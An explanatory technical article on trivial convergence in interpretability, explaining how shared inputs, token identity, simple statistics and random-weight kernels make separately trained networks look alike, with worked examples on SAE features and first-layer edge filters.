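# Trivial convergence: the similarity neural networks share because they read the same inputs

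## Why networks that read the same input must look partly alike

Trivial convergence is similarity between neural networks that comes from their shared input, its encoding or its simple statistics, rather than from any deeper computation they share. It is a problem for interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks. They often train two networks separately, find matching internal patterns, and take the match as evidence that both networks learned to solve the task the same way. Some matches are evidence of that, but others would appear between almost any two networks, because networks that read the same sentence all encode which words it contains.

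### Layers, activations and features

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the result to the next layer. The entries of a layer's output are its neurons (or units), and a neuron's value on a given input is its activation. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the last layer's output is useful, such as the right label for a photograph or a good guess at the next word.

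To compare two networks, a researcher feeds both the same inputs. In their survey of similarity measures, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) write the activations of one layer as a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. Row 7 comes from the same photograph or word in both networks' matrices, but the columns have no natural correspondence, because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary and the two layers may differ in width. Any comparison therefore has to start from the rows. If the inputs behind rows 7 and 12 are nearly identical, those two rows will usually lie close together in both matrices, which can by itself raise a similarity score.

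A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on the image classifier InceptionV1, describes features ranging from curves at a particular angle to floppy ears and dog heads. A feature sometimes corresponds to a single neuron, but more generally it corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer.

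Single neurons are often a poor guide. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely reason is that the network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for pulling them apart. It is a small second network that rewrites each activation vector x as a sum:

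$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here each d_i is a direction from a large dictionary, f_i(x) is the activation of feature i (zero or positive), and b is a constant vector.

Training an SAE on a large set of activation vectors adjusts its weights to reduce both the squared error of the reconstruction and the sum of the feature activations. Reducing the sum pushes most feature activations to zero. A common variant, which *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) uses, drops the sum and keeps only the k largest feature activations. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion vectors from a layer of 512 neurons and learned dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. Training doesn't take into account what the model later does with its activations. An SAE therefore learns whatever patterns recur often enough in the model's activations, and Bricken and colleagues acknowledge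 that its features could in theory reflect structure in the text that is irrelevant to how the network functions.

### Tokens, embeddings and the residual stream

Before a language model processes text, a fixed procedure called the tokenizer splits it into tokens from a set vocabulary. Common words are usually single tokens, while rare words are split into several. The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. The same token starts from the same embedding wherever it occurs, although some models add a vector to mark its position.

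The text then passes through the layers of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a part that works on each position separately, a small network with the abbreviation MLP. Neither part replaces the vector at a position. Both add to it, and the running sum is the residual stream. In the notation of *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), where r is the sum at position t after ℓ layers:

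$$\mathbf{r}_t^{(\ell+1)} = \mathbf{r}_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}_t^{(\ell)}$$

Applying the equation repeatedly gives the embedding plus everything the layers have added, so the embedding is still a term in the sum at the last layer.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, observe that information in the residual stream persists unless a later layer deletes it. They saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this, and they found that embeddings mostly occupy a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions. So token identity need not dominate a model's deep layers, but it remains there by default.

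### The universality hypothesis

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers of the same design on the same photographs, from four different random starts. The four reached nearly the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. Did they get there with the same internal features? For a neuron a in one network and a neuron b in the same layer of another, the team computed the correlation of their activations over a common set of images:

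$$\mathrm{corr}(a,b) = \frac{E[(a-\mu_a)(b-\mu_b)]}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_b}$$

where μ is a neuron's mean activation and σ its standard deviation. This is the activation correlation, still the usual measure for matching features across models. Li and colleagues then paired each neuron with its best match. In the first layer, where image networks learn edge filters, the best pairs correlated at close to 1 and the worst at about 0.3. Some features turned up reliably in several networks and others did not. Groups of neurons often spanned the same small subspace in two networks even where the individual neurons differed.

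Five years later Olah and colleagues stated the general claim: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. The claim is now called the universality hypothesis. Its proponents called it speculative and their own evidence anecdotal. That evidence was mainly curve detectors and a second low-level feature that recurred in image networks of several designs. The question is still open for language models. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) asks, in almost the same terms used in 2015, whether two teams that use the same architecture and data end up with the same attention heads.

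Researchers take universality as evidence that features are real and that they are important. Bricken and colleagues trained a second copy of their small language model from a different random start and looked in it for features matching those of the first. A feature for Arabic script, for instance, had a match with an activation correlation of 0.91. They argue that such recurrence is evidence that features are "real", or at least reproducible, since they would not expect artefacts of a single SAE run to reappear in another model. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* proposes searching for universal features and circuits as a way to find the important ones.

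The other inference is that lessons carry over from one model to the next. Olah and colleagues suggest that if universality held in its strongest sense, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of visual features. If it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year. Some work already depends on whether universality holds. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examines Anthropic's claims about SAE features in its own model, Claude 3.0 Sonnet. Because the model's internals were not accessible, the paper tests the publicly available Llama 3.1 8B instead and assumes a weak form of universality to treat the results as indicative of Claude.

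Papers define "weak" and "strong" universality differently. In the coffee paper, strong universality means that all models necessarily converge on certain basic computations, and weak universality means that features depend on task, data and architecture, so models that share these end up with similar features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, uses "weak" for models that run the same algorithms on possibly different internal encodings and "strong" for convergence of the encodings themselves. Shared input complicates all four definitions because it can raise the correlation between features even when no common algorithm produces them.

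Olah and colleagues had already warned about correlation as evidence. A detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies would correlate highly because fur and dogs appear in the same photographs, but they are importantly different features. Their remedy was to characterise the features in each model one by one. Computing correlations takes much less work, and researchers often use them for dictionaries of thousands of features.

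### Three sources of agreement

Two networks can be similar because structure in the input survives almost any processing, because training extracts simple statistics from the input, or because the networks share some computation. A single similarity score can reflect all three.

**Input structure** comes through even when the weights are random. Take one layer with D neurons and random weights w, and measure the similarity of two inputs x and x′ by multiplying their activations neuron by neuron and averaging:

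$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\phi(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\phi(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}') \;\longrightarrow\; E_{\mathbf{w}}\big[\phi(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\phi(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}')\big]$$

where φ is the layer's non-linear function. As D grows, the law of large numbers takes the average to the expected value on the right, which depends on the two inputs and on the distribution of the weights, but not on the particular weights that either network happened to draw. Two wide random layers of the same design therefore nearly agree about which inputs resemble each other, although no neuron in one has a counterpart in the other. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists this among the known causes of convergence.

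Language models can also look alike because of their vocabulary. At the embedding layer, every activation vector comes from a finite list with one entry per token. Even if two models' lists are numerically unrelated, the vector for a frequent token recurs throughout the training data of an SAE trained on either model, and the SAE can lower its error by giving that vector its own direction. This produces a single-token feature, which fires on one vocabulary item whatever the context, and the corresponding feature in the other model fires at exactly the same places. Bricken and colleagues saw something close to this when they randomly shuffled the weights of their trained model and ran the SAE again. They report many single-token features from this run, for "span", "file", "nature" and the full stop, and others that they could not interpret. They do not report the features for Arabic or DNA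 sequences from it.

Single-token features are also the easiest to check, because the vocabulary gives an exact list of the tokens they should match. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) chooses them partly for that reason. But features that fire on the same token may still function differently. Removing a token's feature could wipe out that token with one family of SAEs, while with another family on the same base model, something else replaced the feature almost immediately.

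A network learns **simple statistics** of its input through training, but needs very little computation to use them. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which predicts the next token directly from the current token's embedding. The best it can do is learn bigram statistics, meaning how often one token follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every larger transformer also contains this direct path. Two models trained on similar text will both learn these frequencies, and their activations will reflect them. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) found that a part of a language model that does bigram prediction, with only 0.17% of the parameters outside the embeddings, recreated many of the similarities among the full model's own layers. Because that comparison is within one model, it is only indirect evidence about similarity between models. SAEs also reflect these statistics.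 According to *Tokenized SAEs* (2025), their features are organised around the most common short token sequences, with a full feature for each of the most common tokens and shared features for rarer tokens of similar meaning.

The universality hypothesis is meant to be about **shared computation**, in which networks combine information across a context, or work out an answer, in the same way. Modular addition is the standard small example. A network reads two numbers a and b and has to output the remainder of a + b after division by n. If all pairs are equally common, knowing only a or only b leaves every answer equally likely, so the frequencies of single tokens don't help. Any similarity in how two networks represent the sum must therefore come from computation. How much similarity there is remains disputed. Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023 that networks trained on identical data learned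 quite different circuits for this task, an apparent counterexample to universality. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), however, argues that the networks' representations are equivalent in their geometry and topology, and concludes that the hypothesis may be true.

All convergence comes from the data in the end, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* cites recent evidence that universal representations may originate in universal structure in data. The trivial kind differs from the rest in how little a network has to compute before the shared structure appears. A lookup table is enough to identify which token is present, and a table of counts is enough for bigrams, but neither can add two numbers modulo n unless it lists every pair.

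The distinction also affects the two inferences differently. A feature that fires on "span" in every model is reproducible, and in that sense real, but it gives no reason to expect that a circuit from one model will turn up in another.

### Splitting a correlation by token

The numerator of the activation correlation is a covariance, and an identity from probability theory, the law of total covariance, divides it in two. Let a and b be the activations of two features in two different models at the same position in a text, and let z be the current token. Then

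$$\mathrm{cov}(a,b) = \mathrm{cov}\big(E[a\mid z],\,E[b\mid z]\big) + E\big[\mathrm{cov}(a,b\mid z)\big]$$

E[a|z] is the average activation of feature a over all occurrences of the token z. The first term on the right measures how much these per-token averages vary together across tokens, and a lookup table indexed by token could reproduce all of it. The second term measures how much a and b vary together across occurrences of the same token, averaged over tokens. If we ignore position, the second term is zero at the embedding layer for any pair of models with the same tokenizer, because each model gives every occurrence of a token the same embedding.

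Suppose one token makes up 5% of a text, as "the" might. Feature A in the first model fires (activation 1) on half of its occurrences and nowhere else. Feature B in the second model does the same on an independently chosen half. For example, A might respond to the word in formal writing and B to the word after a preposition. Each feature is on for 2.5% of all tokens, so its variance is 0.025 × 0.975 = 0.024375. Both are on for a quarter of the token's occurrences, or 1.25% of all tokens, so their covariance is 0.0125 − 0.025² = 0.011875 and their correlation is 0.011875 / 0.024375, about 0.49.

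The correlation of 0.49 between features A and B, which belong to two separately trained models, comes entirely from the token. Once the token is known, A gives no information about B, so the within-token correlation, measured after subtracting each feature's average for the current token, is 0. A researcher who saw only the 0.49 might well count it as a partial match.

Changing which occurrences B selects, and nothing else, shows how the two terms behave:

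| B fires on | Token term | Within-token term | Activation correlation | Within-token correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an independent half | 0.011875 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
| the same half as A | 0.011875 | 0.0125 | 1 | 1 |
| the half that A leaves out | 0.011875 | −0.0125 | −0.03 | −1 |

The token term is identical in all three rows. In the last row, the two features never fire together, but the token term masks almost all of their opposition, so their correlation of −0.03 looks like no relation.

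The inflation grows as features become less selective and fire on more of a token's occurrences. If the token has frequency p and each feature fires on an independently chosen fraction q of its occurrences, the activation correlation is q(1 − p)/(1 − pq), which is about q for a rare token. Two features that each fire on 90% of a rare word's occurrences will correlate at about 0.9, even if the occurrences they skip are unrelated.

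The formula is exact, but its two terms do not correspond neatly to the three sources. The token term contains all agreement that the current token can predict, including agreement that comes from groupings of tokens by meaning that the models had to learn. The within-token term can contain agreement that is still fairly trivial. The Arabic feature in Bricken and colleagues' model is an example. Their tokenizer often splits an Arabic character into two single-byte tokens, and the feature typically fires only on the second. That byte can also occur in characters of other scripts, so the current token alone does not settle whether the text is Arabic, but together with the previous token it usually does.

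The natural response is to let z be a longer description, such as the last two or three tokens, or the tokens together with their position in the text. An input-only baseline then needs more data to estimate the averages. If z is the entire preceding text, it fixes both activations, because each model computes them only from that text. The second term is then zero for every pair of features, including pairs that share a genuine circuit. A within-z correlation therefore has meaning only relative to the description chosen for z, and a researcher has to decide beforehand how much of the input counts as simple.

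## First-layer edge filters in image networks

Networks that read photographs all take a grid of pixels as input, and the values of neighbouring pixels in photographs are highly correlated. The first layer reads those pixels directly, so it is the easiest place to check how much of the similarity between two image networks follows from simple statistics of their input.

Most of the evidence comes from convolutional networks (CNNs). The first layer of a CNN slides a set of filters across the image. A filter is a small block of weights, often 3 pixels high, 3 pixels wide and 3 deep, with one slice each for red, green and blue. At every position, the layer takes the 27 pixel values under the filter, called a patch, multiplies each by its corresponding weight and adds up the results. A layer with 64 filters outputs 64 numbers, or channels, at each position.

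Before training, the filters look like noise. Afterwards many of them show parallel light and dark stripes that fade out away from the centre. A Gabor function describes this shape:

$$g(\mathbf{x}) = e^{-\|\mathbf{x}\|^2/\sigma^2}\cos(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

Here x is the position relative to the filter's centre, σ sets how quickly the stripes fade, and u sets their direction and spacing. The filter gives a large output for an edge or bar of matching orientation and width. Engineers call it an oriented bandpass filter because it passes only a band of spatial frequencies (a range of coarse or fine detail) in one orientation.

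Gabor-like filters are the standard example of universality because researchers keep finding them. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the Universality of Neural Encodings in CNNs*, note that the first layers of CNNs learn them in a wide range of settings. Poggio, Mutch and colleagues (2013), in *Does invariant recognition predict tuning of neurons in sensory cortex?*, compared published recordings from the primary visual cortex of monkeys, cats and mice, and found cells with Gabor-like tuning of similar proportions in all three. The same filters also appear when there is nothing to recognise, so their presence in all these systems does not show that the systems arrived at the same good way to recognise objects.

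### Edge filters from images alone

Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), used neither labels nor a recognition task. They looked for a set of patterns φ_i that could rebuild any small piece of a natural scene as a weighted sum, with as few of the weights a_i as possible far from zero. Up to scaling constants, their method minimises

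$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \beta\sum_i S(a_i)$$

where I is the image patch and β sets how much the sparseness cost S counts. For S they tried |a|, log(1 + a²) and −exp(−a²), with similar results. With |a|, this is nearly the objective of a sparse autoencoder, except that the data are pixels instead of a network's activations.

For each patch, the method finds the best weights for the current patterns, then adjusts the patterns slightly to lower the average loss. Olshausen and Field started with 192 random patterns and trained them on about 400,000 presentations of 16 × 16 patches, cut from ten photographs of nature in the American Northwest. Nearly all the patterns became localised, oriented stripes at various scales.

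The patterns that Olshausen and Field's method learns depend on the training images. When they trained it on artificial images built from a few isolated pixels, it learned single pixels, and when the images were built from a few gratings that filled the whole patch, it learned gratings. The edge patterns therefore reflect something about natural scenes, although the method needs the demand for sparseness to find them.

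A year later, Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, reached similar filters from a different objective. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for a matrix of filters W whose outputs u = Wx on a patch x are statistically independent, which means that their joint probability factorises:

$$p(u_1,\dots,u_N)=\prod_i p_i(u_i)$$

To get there, Bell and Sejnowski passed each output through an S-shaped function, giving values y_i between 0 and 1, and adjusted W to maximise the joint entropy of these values. The joint entropy is

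$$H(y_1,\dots,y_N)=\sum_i H(y_i)-I(y_1,\dots,y_N)$$

where I is the information that the outputs share. Raising the left-hand side tends to spread out each individual output and to reduce the overlap between them. It leads exactly to independent outputs only if the S-shaped function suits the distribution of the underlying components. Bell and Sejnowski had no proof of that for images, but the method had worked repeatedly on sparse signals such as speech.

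They trained 144 filters on 17,595 patches of 12 × 12 pixels from four scenes of trees and leaves. Most of the filters were localised and oriented. Their outputs were also sparse, although the objective did not directly reward sparseness. The kurtosis of the outputs, which measures how often they take extreme values and is zero for a Gaussian distribution, averaged 10.04. *Gaussian-binary restricted Boltzmann machines for modeling natural image statistics* (2017) reports that a third kind of model, trained on natural patches, learned 196 filters fairly similar to those from ICA.

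### What correlations between pixels leave open

Which statistics of the images produce the edges? The simplest candidates are second-order statistics, meaning the variances of pixels and the correlations between pairs of them. A table C of covariances, with one entry per pair, contains all of them. Bell and Sejnowski show that these are not enough by themselves. For filters to remove all the correlations and give outputs of equal variance 1, they need only satisfy

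$$W^{\top}W = C^{-1}$$

and many different sets of filters do. If W satisfies the equation, so does QW for any rotation Q, because the rotation cancels out in the product.

One solution is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which patches vary most. For natural scenes, these are waves that cover the whole patch. Another solution, ZCA, gives a small spot centred on each pixel. The ICA filters also approximately satisfy the equation, but only they look like edges. They were also much sparser than the PCA filters, with an average kurtosis of 3.74, and the ZCA filters, with 4.5. *Natural Image Coding in V1* (Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge, 2009) describes the same pattern across many statistical models of images, in which oriented filters emerge from higher-order correlations.

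Bell and Sejnowski use waves to explain why second-order statistics, the correlations between pairs of pixels, do not capture edges. Any image is a sum of waves, and these statistics record each wave's strength but not its phase, which is where its crests fall. An edge forms where waves of many frequencies line up, so it depends on phase. Scrambling the phases makes the image look like noise but leaves every pairwise correlation intact.

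Principal components can be Gabor-like if something else makes the filters local. Poggio and colleagues simulated visual cells that receive moving natural images through a Gaussian window, bright in the middle and fading outwards, and learn the main principal components of that input. The resulting components were Gabor-like because the window made them local and the motion picked out an orientation. A CNN's filters are also small windows, though with hard borders, so the network's design may be responsible for part of their shape.

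### How closely trained first layers agree

In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss (2022) measured how closely the first layers of different networks agree, then looked for the cause. They compared each network's filters as a whole set, without pairing individual filters.

They first applied PCA to the training patches, which gives a list of directions u_i. For 3 × 3 × 3 patches there are 27. In natural images they correspond roughly to spatial frequencies, running from smooth shading to fine detail. The energy of K filters w_k in direction i is

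$$e_i^2=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mathbf{w}_k\cdot\mathbf{u}_i)^2$$

A first layer's energy profile is the list of all its e_i, and the similarity of two first layers is the correlation between their profiles. Random filters have a nearly flat profile because they have no preferred direction. The profile of trained filters is low for the coarsest and finest detail and peaks in between.

Most of the measurements come from VGG11, a standard CNN, trained on two sets of small photographs of objects (CIFAR10 and CIFAR100) and a set of faces (CelebA). ResNet18 has a different architecture. For the last column, Chowers and Weiss replaced every label with a random one.

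| Dataset | Two random starts | VGG11 and ResNet18 | Trained and initial filters | True and random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 0.99 | 0.87 | −0.13 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR100 | 0.97 | 0.80 | −0.04 | 0.91 |
| CelebA | 0.99 | 0.92 | −0.18 | 0.96 |

Changing the number of first-layer filters made equally little difference, with correlations of 0.98 on all three datasets. So the filters move far from where they start and end up with almost the same profile each time.

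This profile may arise because it is good for recognising objects. Very fine detail is often noise, and very coarse shading often depends on the lighting, so a network would benefit from concentrating on the scales in between. Chowers and Weiss tested this explanation in two ways.

In the first test, they froze the first layer of VGG networks of several depths at its random initial weights and trained the remaining layers on CIFAR10. In the deeper networks, freezing the layer made almost no difference to loss or accuracy, on the training images or on new ones. The later layers evidently learned to compensate. Good performance therefore does not require a first layer with the peaked profile, since a network can also perform well with the flat one.

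The second test used random labels. A network can reach a low training error on randomly labelled photographs only by memorising them, and there is no reason why edges of medium fineness should suit meaningless categories. Yet the profiles correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 with those from true labels, and again only weakly with those of the initial filters (0.03 to 0.14). The common profile therefore does not depend on the categories being meaningful.

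### A formula for the energy profile

That leaves the images, the architecture and the training procedure. To find out how these combine, Chowers and Weiss solved a much simpler network exactly. It has one layer of filters and no non-linear function, and its output is the sum of the filters' responses, each averaged over all positions. Gradient descent trains it to minimise the squared error against the labels by repeatedly adjusting the weights in the direction that most reduces that error.

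In this network every filter receives the same adjustment at every step, because the output depends only on the average filter. The average filter then evolves separately along each direction u_i. How far it moves depends on how strongly the patches vary along that direction and how strongly that variation correlates with the labels. Chowers and Weiss assume that this correlation is zero on average, but in a finite dataset it is never exactly zero. Training amplifies these chance correlations, which tend to be larger in directions where the patches vary more.

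Let λ_i be the root-mean-square size of the patches along u_i (their energy in that direction), η the step size and t the number of steps. If the initial weights are very small, and after dropping constants that are the same for all directions, the energy of the filters is

$$e_i \;\propto\; \frac{\left|1-(1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t\right|}{\lambda_i}$$

The formula no longer contains the labels. It depends only on the second-order statistics of the patches, the step size and the number of steps.

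If two directions have patch energies of 1 and 0.1 and the step size is 0.1, then after 10 steps the relative energy of the filters is (1 − 0.9¹⁰)/1 ≈ 0.65 in the first direction and (1 − 0.999¹⁰)/0.1 ≈ 0.10 in the second.

| Steps | Filter energy where λ = 1 | Filter energy where λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 6.32 |
| limit | 1 | 10 |

Early in training, the filters are most sensitive to the direction in which the patches vary most. By about step 105 they are equally sensitive to both directions, and after that they are more sensitive to the one in which the patches vary less. In the limit, the filter energy in each direction is 1/λ, where λ is the patch energy in that direction. The typical size of the response is the product of these two energies, so it is 1 in both directions, which is known as whitening. Chowers and Weiss prove that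 in this limit responses at different positions in the image are uncorrelated, provided the step size is below 1/λ² for the largest λ.

The energy peaks at an intermediate level of detail because real training stops well before the limit. In photographs, λ is largest for coarse patterns and falls steadily as detail gets finer. Directions with a large λ have nearly converged, so their energies are close to 1/λ and rise with finer detail. Directions with a small λ have barely started to converge, so their energies are still roughly proportional to λ and fall with finer detail. The peak lies where these two regimes meet, and longer training moves it towards finer detail.

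### How well the formula fits real networks

Some of the derivation's assumptions hold better than others. Chowers and Weiss confirmed that the labels are nearly uncorrelated with every principal component, as the derivation assumes, both in CIFAR10 and in ten classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The theorem also assumes that different patches of the same image are uncorrelated, which is false for photographs. In their own measurements, colour values 10 pixels apart still correlate at more than 0.5.

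One step in the proof also seems too strong. Chowers and Weiss argue that with enough data, the size of the chance correlation in each direction settles at its average. But the average and the spread shrink at the same rate as the dataset grows, so the spread remains about three quarters of the average. For a network with a single output, the formula is safer as a statement about typical energies than as an exact prediction for one training run.

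Even so, the formula fits networks that break nearly all of its assumptions. Chowers and Weiss compared its predictions with standard non-linear networks trained on a different loss function. They fixed the step size in the formula and chose the number of steps that gave the best match. The correlation between the predicted and actual profiles was 0.90 on average for five ImageNet models, 0.94 for CIFAR10 and 0.96 for CelebA. For networks trained to tell apart two CIFAR10 classes, such as dogs and frogs, it was between 0.91 and 0.96. Random initial filters reached only 0.1. Because the number of steps was fitted, these figures support the predicted shape of the profile but don't show that the theory can predict a given network's profile at a given point in training.

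Two interventions provide stronger evidence, because the theory predicts their results in advance. In the first, Chowers and Weiss broke the assumption about labels. They sorted the CIFAR10 images by their energy along one principal component, divided them into ten equal groups and used the group number as the label. The labels then depended on the patch statistics, and in the example they show, the correlation between profiles from true and random labels dropped to around 0. In the second, they amplified one component in every patch, which changes λ for that direction without changing how the labels relate to the images. The learned profiles changed as the formula predicts, for both true and random labels.

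Real first layers also partly whiten their input. The correlation between the responses of learned filters 10 pixels apart was around 0.2, where perfect whitening would bring it to zero. Random filters left the correlation almost exactly as high as in the raw colours.

### What the profile measures and what it misses

A common control for trivial convergence is a randomized-weights baseline, which repeats the analysis on untrained networks. Using it here would lead to the wrong conclusion that the agreement between trained networks comes entirely from training on the task, because trained first layers have nothing in common with their initial weights on this measure. Training is necessary, but the random-label test shows that almost any training on photographs is enough. A calculation from patch statistics also reproduces most of the profile without a trained network. The common profile comes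 from simple statistics that untrained networks have not yet extracted.

That conclusion applies to the energy profile, which is a coarse description of a filter bank. Rotating the whole set of filters leaves both the profile and the decorrelation equation unchanged, so the waves from PCA, the spots from ZCA and the edges from ICA would have virtually the same profile. A correlation of 0.99 between two networks means that they are sensitive to the same frequencies to the same degree, but it does not establish that both contain an edge detector at 45 degrees.

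The theory has the same limit, because it does not explain why a real first layer contains edges of many orientations. In the linear network, all the filters learn the same pattern and differ only by what remains of their random starts. Sparse coding and ICA do produce the variety, without labels, from higher-order statistics of the same images. This is good reason to think that the edges also come from the input, but the argument is less direct than the one for the profile, because nobody has shown that a CNN trained to classify photographs in effect minimises Olshausen and Field's sparse-coding objective.

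The recurrence of edge filters can be explained without assuming that they are useful for recognition, so it is weak evidence that two networks recognise objects in the same way. Networks that learn their first layer may well still make good use of these filters.

### Later layers

Hadji and Wildes (2020), in *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, offer a different cause and extend it to the whole network. They attribute the filters to convolution itself, the sliding operation that gives CNNs their name. If the input is a pure wave, a convolution with any filter h returns the same wave multiplied by a constant:

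$$e^{i\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x}} * h(\mathbf{x}) = H(\mathbf{u})\,e^{i\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x}}$$

Waves are the natural units for describing what a convolution does. But a CNN filter covers only a few pixels, and a wave that fades out inside a small window is a Gabor function. Hadji and Wildes conclude that CNNs should learn such filters at every layer, whatever the input. In support, they cite Ralph Linsker's 1986 work, in which a layered network developed oriented filters from random noise.

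Researchers tested the prediction by fitting a Gabor function to every learned filter in three standard networks, AlexNet, ResNet50 and VGG16. Most fitting errors were below 0.1. In AlexNet, the median error was under 0.04 in the first layer and under 0.02 in every later layer. For comparison, adding about 6% noise to a perfect Gabor filter produces an error of 0.04.

These errors are hard to interpret because Hadji and Wildes don't report how well the function fits untrained filters. Many filters in these networks are only 3 × 3, and a function with at least three adjustable parameters might fit nine random numbers quite well too. The theoretical argument is also incomplete, because the equation above holds for every filter h, including a random one, and so doesn't favour filters that look like waves. To explain why training would produce such filters, Hadji and Wildes have to assume that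 it pushes each layer to represent as much of its input as possible. Independence from the input also can't fully explain the first layer, where Chowers and Weiss changed the learned profile by changing the images.

The two causes are compatible. Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis (2023) also analyse learning in linear CNNs in *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset*, and find that the structures of the dataset and the convolutional network together determine how learning proceeds.

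A filter in a deeper layer combines neighbouring positions, as a first-layer filter does, and also combines the channels that the previous layer produced. Guth and Ménard analysed these two operations separately. For the spatial part, they collected all the filters of a layer, computed how the weights at different positions vary together, and extracted the main patterns (the eigenvectors of the covariance). From the second layer onwards, VGG networks had nearly the same small set of patterns at every depth. The set was the same for filters 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide and for CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and ImageNet. Networks trained on random labels also had it, slightly distorted, so the result of the random-label test for the spatial part is the same in deeper layers as in the first.

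The channels are harder to compare because their order and mixture differ between networks. Guth and Ménard therefore trained simplified networks that learned only how to mix channels, with the spatial patterns fixed in advance. They rotated one network's activations to match the other's as closely as possible, applied the same rotation to the next layer's weights, and compared the covariances of the weights. On their scale, 0 is the similarity between a covariance and a randomly rotated copy of itself, and 1 is the highest similarity expected between two samples from the same distribution.

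Networks trained on different datasets, including two sets of ImageNet classes with no overlap, had similar channel patterns over a range of layers, and the similarity faded with depth. When one network was trained on true labels and the other on random labels, the similarity was only about 0.2. Unlike the similarity in the first layer, this similarity depends heavily on whether the labels are related to the images.

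This is some evidence that deeper layers share more than a by-product of training on photographs, but the cause is unclear. The networks with random labels trained four times as long as the others, which could account for part of the difference. All the datasets consist of natural photographs reduced to the same size, so common image statistics might still explain why networks trained on them have similar channel patterns. Guth and Ménard also found that two networks trained on different sets of random labels have similar channel patterns up to about the fifth layer, so agreement that deep can arise without meaningful categories. Measuring how much of the agreement under true labels arises this way would require keeping the categories and changing the image statistics, as Chowers and Weiss did for the first layer.

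## What untrained networks inherit from their input

Some similarity between networks exists before any training, unlike the energy profile of first-layer filters. In wide random layers of the same design, the similarity between any two inputs is nearly the same from one layer to another, and a short calculation gives its approximate value.

### Inner products in a random layer

The simplest case is a linear layer, which multiplies its input by random weights and applies no non-linear function. The inner product x·x′ measures how similar two inputs are, given their lengths and the angle between them. Suppose the layer has D neurons, and its weights are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. For two inputs, the average product of activations then approaches the inner product itself:

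$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x})(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}')\;\longrightarrow\;\mathbf{x}^{\top}E[\mathbf{w}\mathbf{w}^{\top}]\,\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{x}'$$

The expected value in the middle is the identity matrix, because different weights are uncorrelated. A wide random layer therefore leaves the inner products between inputs almost unchanged. With Gaussian weights and inputs of length 1, the typical error is √((1 + u²)/D), where D is the number of neurons and u is the cosine of the angle between the inputs. For 1,000 neurons and u = 0.5, the error is about 0.035.

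Most networks also apply a non-linear function, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. With Gaussian weights, the numbers w·x and w·x′ have a joint Gaussian distribution that depends only on the lengths of x and x′ and the angle θ between them. The expected product of the two activations can depend on nothing else. To calculate it, we only need the part of w that lies in the plane of the two inputs. This part has an average squared length of 2 and points in a uniformly random direction α. Both activations are positive only if it lies within 90 degrees of both inputs, so

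$$E[\phi(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\phi(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}')]=\frac{\|\mathbf{x}\|\|\mathbf{x}'\|}{\pi}\int_{\theta-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\alpha\,\cos(\alpha-\theta)\,d\alpha=\frac{\|\mathbf{x}\|\|\mathbf{x}'\|}{2\pi}\big[\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big]$$

This is the arc-cosine kernel, which Cho and Saul introduced in 2009. Rescaled so that identical inputs score 1, it gives the cosine between the activation vectors of two inputs. In the notation of *Random Features for Kernel Approximation* (2020), with u again the cosine between the inputs themselves:

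$$\kappa_1(u)=\frac{1}{\pi}\Big(u\,(\pi-\arccos u)+\sqrt{1-u^2}\Big)$$

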